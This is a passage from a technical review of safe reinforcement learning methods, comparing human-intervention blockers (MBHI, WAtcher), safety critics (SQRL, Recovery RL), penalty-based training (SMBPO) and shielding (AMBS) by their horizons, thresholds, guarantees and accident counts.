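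MBHI learned from less data and caused fewer catastrophes than the other methods. The safety comparison with PPO, DDPG and STEVE shows little, because they have no blocker and learn about barriers by running into them. The comparison with HIRL is more informative. HIRL failed in the four tasks where the agent can't stop at once, as expected from the agent's stopping distance.

However, MBHI differs from the original HIRL in its planner as well as its forecast. The planner can search for a safe action, while HIRL in Atari used simple substitutes. A blocker that looked further ahead but still used simple substitutes might do better than HIRL and worse than MBHI. Xu and colleagues tested the forecast more cleanly by varying the number of imagined steps while keeping the rest of the system the same. The lengths they chose, ten steps in one version of PuckWorld and one step in the other, fit the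 physics of the two pucks.

Five training runs are reasonable for comparing how fast agents learn, but they provide much less evidence about rare accidents. Even if a system had no catastrophes in five runs, its true chance of having at least one per run could be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Every task was also simulated, with no sensor failures and no barriers moving in ways the model had never seen.

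### The price of the labels and the unprotected start

People spent three to five hours labeling data for each task, or 15 to 25 hours for all five. The time per task is close to the 4.5 hours that HIRL needed for an Atari game, so look-ahead did not reduce supervision time. If each observation took 0.8 seconds, as in Pong, a person could label 13,500 to 22,500 observations in three to five hours.

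Even this required keeping the agents close to obstacles, which makes ρ small in HIRL's labor formula. Outside a simulator, if a slow-braking machine starts at speed next to an obstacle, it can be too late to prevent a collision by the time the person reacts, so some of the labeled catastrophes would actually happen.

Xu and colleagues then had the agent act at random for the first 100,000 frames. The look-ahead can't protect the agent until the dynamics models are trained. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, 100,000 frames would be nearly three hours of random movement among obstacles it must never touch.

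Trained blockers could judge single actions during this period, as in HIRL, but this would protect only an agent that can stop at once, and in four of the five tasks it can't. MBHI therefore lacks the early protection that HIRL had, where a person watched the agent from its first frame.

Engineers could instead train the first models on recordings of a cautious controller they already trust. Those recordings would contain little data from near a barrier, so the models would be least accurate there. A person would still have to supply examples of danger for the blockers.

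### How one optimistic model can outvote three

The thresholds in MBHI range from 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the task. They apply to an average over four dynamics models and four blockers, so meeting them requires nearly complete agreement.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a blocker gives 1 to transitions that show contact with the barrier and 0 to all others. The following table shows what happens at the lowest threshold, 0.96.

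| What the ensemble predicts | Highest average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four models show contact at the same step, and all blockers recognize it | 1.00 | Blocked |
| The same, but one blocker misses the contact in one rollout | 0.94 | Allowed |
| Three models show contact and the fourth shows a clear path | 0.75 | Allowed |
| All four models show contact, each at a different step | 0.25 | Allowed |

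In the second row, one score out of sixteen is enough to let the action through. In the third, three of the four models predict a collision, but the agent still takes the action. If three models predict a catastrophe with certainty, the blockers' average score for the fourth model must still reach 0.84 to block the action at a threshold of 0.96, and 0.96 at a threshold of 0.99.

The result in the last row comes from averaging over the models at each step before taking the maximum over the steps. This order can lower the score when the models agree that an accident will happen but disagree about when. If the program took the maximum within each rollout first and then averaged, the result would be 1. The problem is less severe with real blockers, because their scores can rise before contact and stay high after it, so the dangerous steps in different rollouts overlap.

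MBHI averages over its ensemble, so greater disagreement among the models about a possible catastrophe lowers the estimate of danger and makes the agent more likely to continue, even though disagreement is supposed to serve as a warning. This matters most at the edge of a barrier, where a well-protected agent has collected little data.

A stricter rule would block the action if any one model predicts a catastrophe, but it would cause more false alarms. If each of four models wrongly predicts a catastrophe 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, this rule blocks nearly 4 percent of harmless actions. A lower threshold on the average is a compromise. At 0.7, for example, three confident models would be enough to block an action. Another option is to penalize the agent when its models disagree, as *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) does for a robot hand. Some later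 safety filters for robot arms treat uncertainty itself as a danger.

### One model behind both the check and the fallback

In MBHI, the blockers score forecasts from the same dynamics models that the planner uses to search for a safe alternative. If all four models underestimate how far a puck slides at high speed, the check triggers too late and the planner then chooses a plan that brakes too gently. A separate fallback, such as a fixed rule to brake as hard as possible, would at least not repeat the models' error.

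*Physical AI* describes the general problem that a shared failure in sensing, modeling or timing can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the assumptions behind the fallback. It recommends testing the safeguards together as well as individually. In MBHI, testing the blockers on recorded states would not reveal the sliding error, because the blockers may be right about every state they receive.

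The check predicts whether the agent's own policy will end in catastrophe, but it does not test whether the planner could still prevent one after the next action. In PuckWorld-L, the extra three steps of look-ahead usually make up for this by leaving the planner room to brake. With a more complicated body, the policy's forecast could look harmless for ten steps while the agent loses its last chance to avoid a catastrophe. Methods that prove before each action that the agent will still be able to return to safety address this problem directly.

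Xu and colleagues do not prove any guarantee for MBHI. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic difficulty. Human takeover ensures that no violations occur only if the human can always provide the right action, and a learned system in the human's place works only as well as its model. Peng and colleagues make the dependence on errors exact for a person who supervises an agent. They show that the expected discounted number of violations is at most

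(κ + εψ)/(1 − γ).

Here κ bounds the chance, at each step, that the agent attempts an undesired action and the person doesn't intervene. The person intervenes in a fraction ψ of steps, and ε bounds the chance that the person's own action is undesired. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.0001, ε = 0.002 and ψ = 5%, the bound is 0.02.

The same formula would apply to a learned check and planner. For MBHI, κ would be the rate at which the check misses a catastrophe, and ε the rate at which the planner's replacement fails. The formula still holds when the check and planner share a model, because it does not require their errors to be independent. But it gives no assurance until someone has bounded both rates in the states the agent will actually reach, and the shared model makes that harder because the same mistake can raise both rates.

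*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends that the world model pass its predictions and uncertainty to a separate safety filter, which would accept, change or reject the action under its own assumptions. Before relying on a prediction, the system would check that its observations are recent, that the model applies to the current situation and that the backup is feasible. In MBHI, a single comparison with a threshold determines whether the action goes ahead.

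### From the puck to robot arms in 2026

MBHI's combination of features is still unusual. *SafeDojo* (2026) groups safe reinforcement learning methods by whether they prevent violations before they happen in the real world and whether they learn the safety signal from data. In its table, control-theoretic methods and world models that work on state descriptions predict danger but rely on a hand-written definition of it. SafeDojo itself, which uses a video model for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, does both. By these criteria, MBHI already did both in 2021, though only on small simulated tasks.

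Much of the later research on human intervention relies on a person without checking actions against an imagined future. Peng and colleagues cite MBHI among earlier methods in which people intervene and take control. In their method, a person accompanies the agent throughout training, has to foresee danger unaided, and takes over whenever necessary. The agent learns to rate the human's actions above those the human rejected. Their driving agents needed no reward function, and one learned to drive in the CARLA simulator within 20 minutes.

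*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) again uses a forecast, here to help a person decide whether to intervene. The program predicts where the agent will go if it repeats its current action for several steps and draws the path on the screen. When the person intervenes, the program assumes that the correction would also be better than the agent's action in the next L predicted states, and trains the agent on those states as well. Training misses risky states if L is too small, and applies the correction where a person would do something else if L is too large. The paper's bound on the agent's shortfall reflects this trade-off, which resembles the one in choosing MBHI's look-ahead.

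Other researchers have automated the intervention without using a world model to look ahead. Lin and colleagues train a scheduler that compares the learned values of three controllers for a robot arm: the policy being trained, a controller that steers back to a successful demonstration, and a program of fixed movements. A person still has to prevent accidents, but the share of human control is 0.77 percent, compared with 54.03 percent for an earlier method in which an operator makes all the corrections.

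*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest current relative of MBHI, a system for robot arms. The system is built around a world-action model, a network that generates both a robot's next movements and a video of their outcome. The policy proposes 16 commands at a time. Before the arm moves, the video part of the network predicts the outcome of those commands, and a small separate network scores the risk of each command and of the whole sequence. As in MBHI, only the highest score is used. If that score reaches a threshold, the arm retreats. The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that otherwise takes 92.

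WAtcher's fallback is simpler than MBHI's. In simulation, the arm holds its grip and moves back in small steps towards the place where the last accepted sequence began, and it stops after three rejections in a row. No planner searches the world model for an escape, so a wrong forecast can't produce a dangerous replacement plan. This works because an arm can usually go back the way it came, which a car that is braking too late can't do.

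In 400 simulated trials on familiar tasks, WAtcher reduced the share with a hazardous event, such as a collision or a dropped object, from 27.0 percent to 10.8 percent. The same network without the imagined images used only the current camera views, the position of the arm and the planned commands, and it reduced the share to 16.8 percent, so the imagined outcome accounts for a bit more than a third of the improvement. It helped most with slips and falls, which the planned movement alone does not reveal. A geometric collision check, given an exact description of the scene, cut trials with unwanted contacts from 52 to 11. It cut trials in which an object lost its support only from 56 to 49, while WAtcher cut them to 25.

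Shan and colleagues also tested whether frequent retreats alone would make a system look safe. In a smaller set of trials with randomized scenes, they rejected commands at random, at the same rate as WAtcher. Hazardous trials fell only from 27.5 to 25.0 percent, compared with 10.0 percent under WAtcher, so the timing of retreats matters far more than their frequency. They also simulated a perfect detector that rejects exactly the hazardous sequences, and 3.8 percent of trials were still hazardous. Because this detector misjudges no proposals, those accidents must come from something outside the accepted sequences, such as the retreat itself.

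In 60 staged situations on a real robot arm, MBHI reduced hazards from 43 to 6. Without the imagined images, there were 13 hazards. On four unfamiliar simulated tasks, hazards fell less, from 29.8 to 17.3 percent, so the learned judgment of danger transfers only partly.

The researchers got the labels by causing accidents on purpose. Their program altered expert movements, for example by loosening the grip on an object or aiming the hand into the table, and recorded what happened. Of the 25,434 labeled examples, 7,392 were hazardous. Most of the work took place in simulators, and adapting the check to the real arm took only 258 examples, which a person verified. This is far more efficient than having someone watch a puck for several hours. But the network still learned from accidents, and a robot that works near people would need examples of accidents involving people, which nobody can stage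 with real people. Shan and colleagues used simulated scenes for the knife-and-hand cases.

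## Penalising imagined accidents, compared with safety critics: SMBPO

MBHI and WAtcher forecast the outcome of each proposed action while the agent is running, whereas a safety critic estimates the risk directly. SMBPO (Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization), by Thomas and colleagues, also forecasts outcomes, but only during training. The agent learns in a world model where accidents carry a penalty, and its actions are not checked once training ends.

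### How a safety critic learns

The labels for a safety critic mark only the catastrophe itself, with c = 1 for a catastrophic state and c = 0 for any other. The critic has to learn the earlier warning signs from them. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define its output as

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, E is the average over what might happen, and γ_risk is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step through the value of the next. If a car hits a pedestrian, training first moves the estimate for the collision towards 1, then the estimate for the action just before it towards γ_risk, then the one before that towards γ_risk², and so on. A catastrophe ends the episode, so each run can contain only one, and if γ_risk were 1, Q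 would be the probability that a catastrophe ever happens.

In practice γ_risk is lower, which limits how early the critic can give a warning. If a catastrophe is certain in k steps, Q is γ_risk to the power k. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and rejected actions with an estimate above 0.3. At these settings, an accurate critic rejects an action if a collision is certain in five steps (0.33) but allows it if the collision is six steps away (0.26). A safety critic therefore also has a look-ahead horizon, although it never predicts a state. To cover the 21 steps that the car needs at 30 mph, γ_risk would have to be above 0.94 at the same threshold. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised γ_risk too far, high estimates spread over so many states that it became hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

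A critic also needs examples of failure. If the recordings contain no catastrophe, a critic that predicts zero risk everywhere fits them perfectly. A world model may not need such examples if an engineer's rule can identify a collision in a predicted state.

### Rejecting risky actions: SQRL

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, collect the failures where failing does little harm, for example in a simulator or with a slow-moving robot. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), trains a policy and a critic on an easy task and then transfers both to a harder one. At each step of the harder task, the program draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one instead of switching to a separate fallback policy.

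To improve the critic, the program deliberately chooses actions just below the threshold during the easy task, because these are the most informative about where danger begins. It also trains the critic on recent runs in which the critic was already filtering the actions. If the data included older runs, a cautious action could look dangerous merely because an untrained policy crashed soon after taking it.

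Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5 percent of the time during learning, and a standard agent fell about three times as often. In the second, the agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way around, and it fell into the lava 1 percent of the time. Raising the risk threshold ε from 0.05 to 0.2 made it take the bridge instead of the longer way. In the third, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the standard agent became better at rotating it.

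Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted risk stays below ε for every policy the agent tries on the new task. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right and that its training data cover everything the agent will encounter. It also assumes that every non-failure state has an action that can lead to another non-failure state, which rules out irrecoverable states. The experiments do not rely on these assumptions. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared an SQRL critic with the exact answer on a system simple enough to solve. The critic identified most of the safe states correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

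### Calling a fallback policy: Recovery RL

Recovery RL switches to a recovery policy when the estimated risk is high. This policy is trained only to lower the estimated risk, while the task policy learns only to earn reward. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. One is a network that outputs the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other is a planner that uses model predictive control in a learned world model to keep the total risk low.

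After an override, the program records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. The task policy therefore learns as though dangerous actions led to rescues. HIRL and MBHI penalize the rejected action, but Recovery RL adds no penalty. Without the relabeling, the agent rarely completed its task.

The researchers produced the examples of failure on purpose. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a real robot, they recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which included contact with an obstacle. Training on such data before the task was essential, while continuing to update the critic and the recovery policy during it mattered much less. In a simulated task where a gripper pulls a block from among others without toppling any, 1,000 recorded steps worked about as well as the usual 20,000.

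The real robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms. Guided by camera images, it had to bring the tip of its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

counted over the whole of training. In six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the best of the earlier methods. On the robot, with three runs, it scored about three times higher than a Lagrangian method, which adds a risk term to the policy's objective and adjusts the weight of that term to keep the risk below a limit.

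This score suits tasks in which failures are undesirable but tolerable. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, as does an agent with 9 successes and no violations, but only the second is acceptable if a violation would be catastrophic.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also examined what went wrong in the remaining violations. The table gives the share that occurred while the recovery policy was in control.

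| Task | Network as recovery policy | Planner as recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Real robot | 0% | not tested |

A high share means the critic usually detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation the recovery policy couldn't handle. On the real robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had missed the danger. The researchers suggest calling a human supervisor when a recovery policy is hard to learn. Doing so could have helped in most of the simulated tasks, but not on the robot, because the critic gave no warning before the violations.

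The planner did much better than the network in the two block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. If so, a world model would be useful even in a system that relies on a critic to detect danger.

### SMBPO: learning from accidents that did not happen

SMBPO needs a rule from an engineer that says which states are unsafe, for instance that a walking robot has fallen over. Training then goes as follows:

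1. The agent takes random actions to collect the first data.
2. The program trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and the reward.
3. It picks states that the agent has really visited and runs the current policy for ten imagined steps from each. At every step, a randomly chosen model makes the prediction.
4. If a predicted state is unsafe, the program assigns it a large negative value.
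5. The policy learns from a mixture of 10 percent real and 90 percent imagined steps.
6. The agent acts in the real environment for an episode, which adds new data, and the program returns to step 2.

Imagined rollouts that start from real states can be short, which limits the build-up of error. The trained policy is an ordinary network that chooses actions without a search. Thomas and colleagues prefer this to model predictive control, which may be too slow for real-time robot control and considers rewards only within its short horizon. The computation is done during training instead, and a single run took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

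SMBPO's drawback is that nothing stops a dangerous action if the policy makes a mistake. The Atari agents that learned from penalties alone had the same problem. However, SMBPO's penalties can come from imagined accidents, so the agent may need fewer real ones to learn from.

### How large the penalty has to be

If the penalty is too small, an agent may choose actions that earn a large reward before causing an accident. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large the penalty must be to prevent this. In their calculation, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. They also assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, H*.

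The most that an unsafe action can earn is the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps, followed by −C forever. With discount factor γ, this comes to

[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leaves the agent able to avoid violations forever, so it is worth at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, or r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe action is worth less than this if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

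With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives the following values. The last column gives the single penalty, C/(1 − γ), that is equivalent to the endless series of penalties.

| H* | Minimum C | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

For H* = 10, the agent can earn at most 9.6 before the crash. A single penalty of 10.6, which discounting reduces to 9.6 over ten steps, cancels this. For H* = 500, the agent can earn nearly 100 before the crash, and by then discounting has reduced the penalty to less than a hundredth of its size.

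A large penalty makes errors in the world model more harmful. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 1 percent chance of an immediate crash. With H* = 500, the expected loss is about 151, which exceeds the maximum of 100 the agent could earn, so the agent would give up the task to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. With H* = 10, the expected loss is about 0.11. Thomas and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off, where larger values of C reduced violations but slowed learning. The program normally recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far.

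The formula applies to environments without randomness. The paper's appendix sketches an extension to random ones, in which p is the accident probability at which an action counts as irrecoverable, and q is a lower bound on the probability that the accident then happens within H steps. Its penalty formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p, but Thomas and colleagues also note that q cannot be greater than p, so this is impossible. With rewards from 0 to 1, no penalty satisfies the condition, and the extension would need a different argument.

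### A theorem for a more cautious algorithm

A learned model is never exact, so the safety theorem uses one that predicts a set of possible next states. The model is calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. The agent rates each action by the worst state in the set, so if the model is calibrated, the rating can't be higher than the action's true value.

If C is large enough, the true value of every unsafe action is below r_min/(1 − γ), so its rating is too. The action with the highest rating must therefore be safe if at least one action has a rating of r_min/(1 − γ) or more. This threshold is 0 when rewards range from 0 to 1. If no action reaches it, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the highest-rated action is safe. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen far from the recorded data, where the set has to be large to ensure that it contains the truth.

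The algorithm Thomas and colleagues ran averages over the models' predictions instead of taking the worst. Suppose four of five models give a shortcut a value of 50, and the fifth predicts a crash, with a value of −11. If all five give a slower route a value of 30, the averaging agent takes the shortcut, because its average is 37.8, while the agent in the theorem uses the worst prediction and takes the slower route. MBHI's average has a similar weakness. Thomas and colleagues kept the average because it worked better in practice. Using the worst case probably made the agent too cautious to explore.

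The theorem would still not apply if the method went back to using the worst case. An ensemble predicts only a handful of exact next states, and in a continuous environment the true one will almost never be among them. The agent also chooses its actions partly at random during training, whereas the theorem requires it to take the highest-rated action.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to planning for the worst case. Its algorithm samples several plausible models of the environment and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. The policy must therefore avoid an accident even if only one of the sampled models predicts it.

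### Look-ahead against safety critics on four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the running Cheetah, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. The robots were rewarded for moving forward. Falling over counted as a violation for every robot except the Cheetah, which committed a violation if its head touched the ground. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward would not already encourage safety.

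The experiments compared SMBPO with four methods that use a safety critic: SQRL, Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method, and RCPO (reward constrained policy optimization), which subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward. Each method was trained five times, and SMBPO used a horizon of ten steps, which worked slightly better than five. SMBPO's returns were similar to or higher than those of the critic-based methods, and it still had some violations, but only a fraction as many as they did.

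The experiments also included MBPO, the algorithm SMBPO is based on, which uses the same kind of learned model but has no penalty. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but caused more violations. SMBPO's advantage must therefore come partly from the penalty, not only from faster learning.

The comparison with safety critics is harder to interpret because SMBPO could apply the engineer's rule to any imagined state, while the critics had to learn what was dangerous from recorded violations. Thomas and colleagues also tested only the version of Recovery RL without a world model, which had done worse than the other version in the block tasks.

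The critics also had very short horizons. The settings that Thomas and colleagues chose for each robot give the following distances, calculated as in the navigation example.

| Robot | γ_risk | Threshold | Furthest certain accident that triggers a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 steps |
| Cheetah | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 steps |
| Ant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Humanoid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 step |

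Even the combination with the longest horizon that the researchers tried, a γ_risk of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.2, reaches only four steps ahead. SMBPO includes its penalty in the ordinary estimate of future reward, where γ is 0.99, so an accident ten steps away keeps 90 percent of its weight, compared with 0.6 percent in a critic with a γ_risk of 0.6. Some of SMBPO's advantage may therefore come from its longer horizon, and a critic with a higher γ_risk might have performed closer to SMBPO. However, the researchers followed the tuning procedure from the Recovery RL paper, and higher values of γ_risk blur the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

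*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) later compared SMBPO with a model-free risk predictor on the same four robots, with three runs each. Both did far better than RCPO and a Lagrangian method. SMBPO did slightly better than the risk predictor on Ant and Cheetah, where the predictor needed more examples of unsafe states at the start, but worse on Hopper and Humanoid. This suggests that a model-free method can match one that uses imagined rollouts on these tasks.

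### Newer comparisons and the accidents they count

Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly favor methods with a learned model, but they often use the weaker standard of a limit on average cost. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, which switches between a trained policy and a planner. The table shows results after five million training steps on one of the paper's tasks, in which a simple robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The last column is the published average cost per step multiplied by five million.

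| Method | Learned model | Final return | Final cost per episode | Total cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | Yes | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| TD-MPC2 (ignores safety) | Yes | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |
| CPO | No | 19.2 | 31.0 | 137,500 |
| CVPO | No | 15.3 | 22.9 | 148,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 14.5 | 19.7 | 180,500 |

The three model-free methods were allowed a cost of 25 per episode, so they were not trained to reach zero. When Latyshev and colleagues lowered the limit for PPO-Lagrangian to 2, its final cost was still 13.5 and its return fell to 8.5. SPOWL had almost the same return as TD-MPC2, with a small fraction of TD-MPC2's final cost. But it accumulated 66,500 units of cost during training, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur before the agent learns a good policy.

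Low cost can also mean that a robot has learned very little. In a task with a four-legged robot, CPO ended with zero cost and zero return. Its average cost during training was lower than SPOWL's, but SPOWL learned the task, with a return of 19.0.

SPOWL plans only three steps ahead. When the planner counted only the costs within those steps, it often detected violations too late. Adding a critic's estimate of later costs helped it detect them earlier, but these estimates were so high at the start of training that a fixed limit blocked most exploration. SPOWL therefore accepts a plan only if its predicted cost is no higher than that of SPOWL's own policy.

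Studies also differ in which accidents they count. *CAPSULE* (2026), which corrects actions using an ensemble of learned models, had the fewest violations of the methods tested on Hopper. This count covers ten test episodes after each training update, so it doesn't show the total during training. *CRAX* (2026) measures how far methods exceed their cost limit during training. P3O learned fastest on average but also exceeded the limit most on seven of eight tasks. On one Humanoid task, its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself.

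In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents trained entirely inside a learned simulator, so they took no real actions and entered no real unsafe states during training. A model-free agent, by comparison, spent about 50,000 steps on grass that it was supposed to avoid. The simulator-trained agents' result excludes any unsafe states entered while collecting data for the simulator or once the agents act in the real environment.

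Longer tasks remain difficult for imagined rollouts. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) divides a task into nearby subgoals and trains the policy that pursues them on imagined outcomes. Adding up danger over every step of rollouts of 10 to 20 steps made training unstable, so the method uses the danger at one randomly chosen step from each rollout instead. It met its cost limit on long navigation and manipulation tasks where earlier methods failed, but it first needed 30,000 random steps in the environment to train the model and the danger estimator.

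*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains on imagined accidents, as SMBPO does, but also uses the world model to train a safety filter, which replaces any action it rejects with the nearest one it allows. During the filter's training, entering a region where the model is uncertain counts as a failure, just like an accident. As the agent collects data, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter allows more actions.

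They tested this on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal and on a simulated walking robot, with ten runs each. The method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with both PPO-Lagrangian and a method that uses a learned model without any protection. On the cart, no run had more than one failure. These counts exclude any failures while collecting the initial data, but the model-free methods also had an uncounted warm-up of the same length.

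The extra caution reduced performance. The unprotected model-based method got higher returns on both tasks, and on the walking robot the protected agent's return stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues conclude that their method does not yet expand the well-understood region efficiently when the state has many dimensions. The walking robot's state has 17 dimensions, far fewer than a camera image.

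## Shielding with a learned world model: AMBS on Atari games

Shielding comes from formal verification, which means proving that a system obeys a written rule. The first shields for reinforcement learning came with a proof that the agent would never break the rule, but an engineer had to describe the environment in advance. SMBPO and the safety critics avoid that work by learning from data, but their safety theorems need assumptions that the experiments did not satisfy. AMBS (approximate model-based shielding) tries to combine the two approaches by forecasting with a learned world model and using statistics to work out how much the forecast can guarantee.

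### A water tank and a game solved in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain their method with a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Building and using the shield takes five steps:

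1. The engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. G(level < 100), for example, means that the level stays below 100 at every step.
2. The engineer gives a coarse description of the environment, called an abstraction. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.
3. A program turns the rule and the abstraction into a safety game. The agent chooses the valve position, and the environment chooses any flow that the abstraction allows. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
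4. The program marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a lost one, and repeats this until it finds no more. From each remaining state, the agent can stay safe forever.
5. While the agent learns, the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

The resulting shield for the tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres in that time, so from 94 litres the level could reach 100. The shield avoids irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones, and it needs no look-ahead horizon because the program has already analysed the whole game.

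Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct and interferes minimally. Correctness means that the agent obeys the rule from the first step of training, with no time limit, and always has at least one action available. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the agent might then break the rule whatever it did next. Neither property depends on the learning algorithm or on how much the agent has learned.

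In a driving simulation, the program computed a shield in two seconds, and the shielded car never hit a wall. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made the player's submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing before it had rescued a diver. The agent never broke these rules, and the shield didn't lower its scores. But the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the game's emulator, while the agent's only input was the screen.

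### What the proof needs

The proof holds only if the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even though the shield worked as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method. They also argue that it is unavoidable, because if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, the shield needs some information about the environment.

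Writing the model is still the main obstacle. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that computes shields and connects them to standard training programs. The library also writes the model automatically for simple grid worlds. In one with slippery tiles next to lava, shielded agents rarely fell in, while an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training, even after it had learned to score reasonably well. Users have to write the model for any other environment, and the library can handle only small models. An Atari game stores its state in 128 bytes of memory, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, or more than 10³⁰⁸.

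A classical shield is also poorly suited to chance because it treats every possible outcome as if it will happen. On a slippery tile, it might reject every action. A probabilistic shield instead calculates each action's risk, which is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no probabilistic shield can keep the full classical guarantees of both safety and minimal interference. Suppose, for example, that an agent may have an accident in at most 5 percent of runs. A coin toss sends it down the left or the right path, and each path has a shortcut with an 8 percent risk of an accident. An agent that uses only one of the shortcuts has an accident in 4 percent of runs, but an agent that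 uses whichever shortcut it reaches has one in 8 percent. The shield can't determine what the agent would have done on the other path. If it allows both shortcuts, an agent can exceed the 5 percent limit, and if it blocks either one, it restricts an agent that uses only that shortcut and stays within the limit.

### Checking only the near future

Instead of solving the whole game in advance, a shield can check the next few steps from wherever the agent is. A run satisfies bounded safety if it obeys the rule in every state for the next n steps. When outcomes depend on chance, the condition becomes

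P(no violation in the next n steps) ≥ 1 − Δ,

where Δ is the risk that the designer accepts.

An earlier method for Atari, bounded prescience shielding, tests possible futures in the game's emulator. It looks only five steps ahead because in the worst case it has to try every sequence of actions, and 18 joystick actions give almost 1.9 million five-step sequences. Latent shielding, by Chloe He, Borja León and Francesco Belardinelli, uses a learned world model instead of the emulator and follows only the agent's own policy. These changes let it look 15 steps ahead and made it fast enough to use during training.

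In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) added safety critics to extend the look-ahead and trained a separate fallback policy to avoid violations. Their guarantee applied only to a perfect model. Later that year, they extended it to learned models in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced AMBS.

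### One decision in AMBS

AMBS builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains its policy on imagined rollouts. The world model in DreamerV3 works with a compressed description of the game instead of full images. Goodall and Belardinelli added three learned parts:

- a cost predictor, which should give 10 for a state that breaks the rule and 0 for any other;
- a fallback policy, which ignores the game's reward and learns to keep the predicted cost low;
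- two safety critics, which estimate the future cost of following the task policy.

Experts write the rules in advance, and a program, rather than a person watching the game, labels every state that the agent visits. The cost predictor still has to learn from violations that actually happened. SMBPO could apply the engineer's rule directly to an imagined state, whereas AMBS has to predict from a compressed description of the state whether the rule is broken.

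The settings for the Atari experiments were Δ = 0.1 and n = 30. With each decision covering four frames, 30 steps are about two seconds of play. One decision goes like this:

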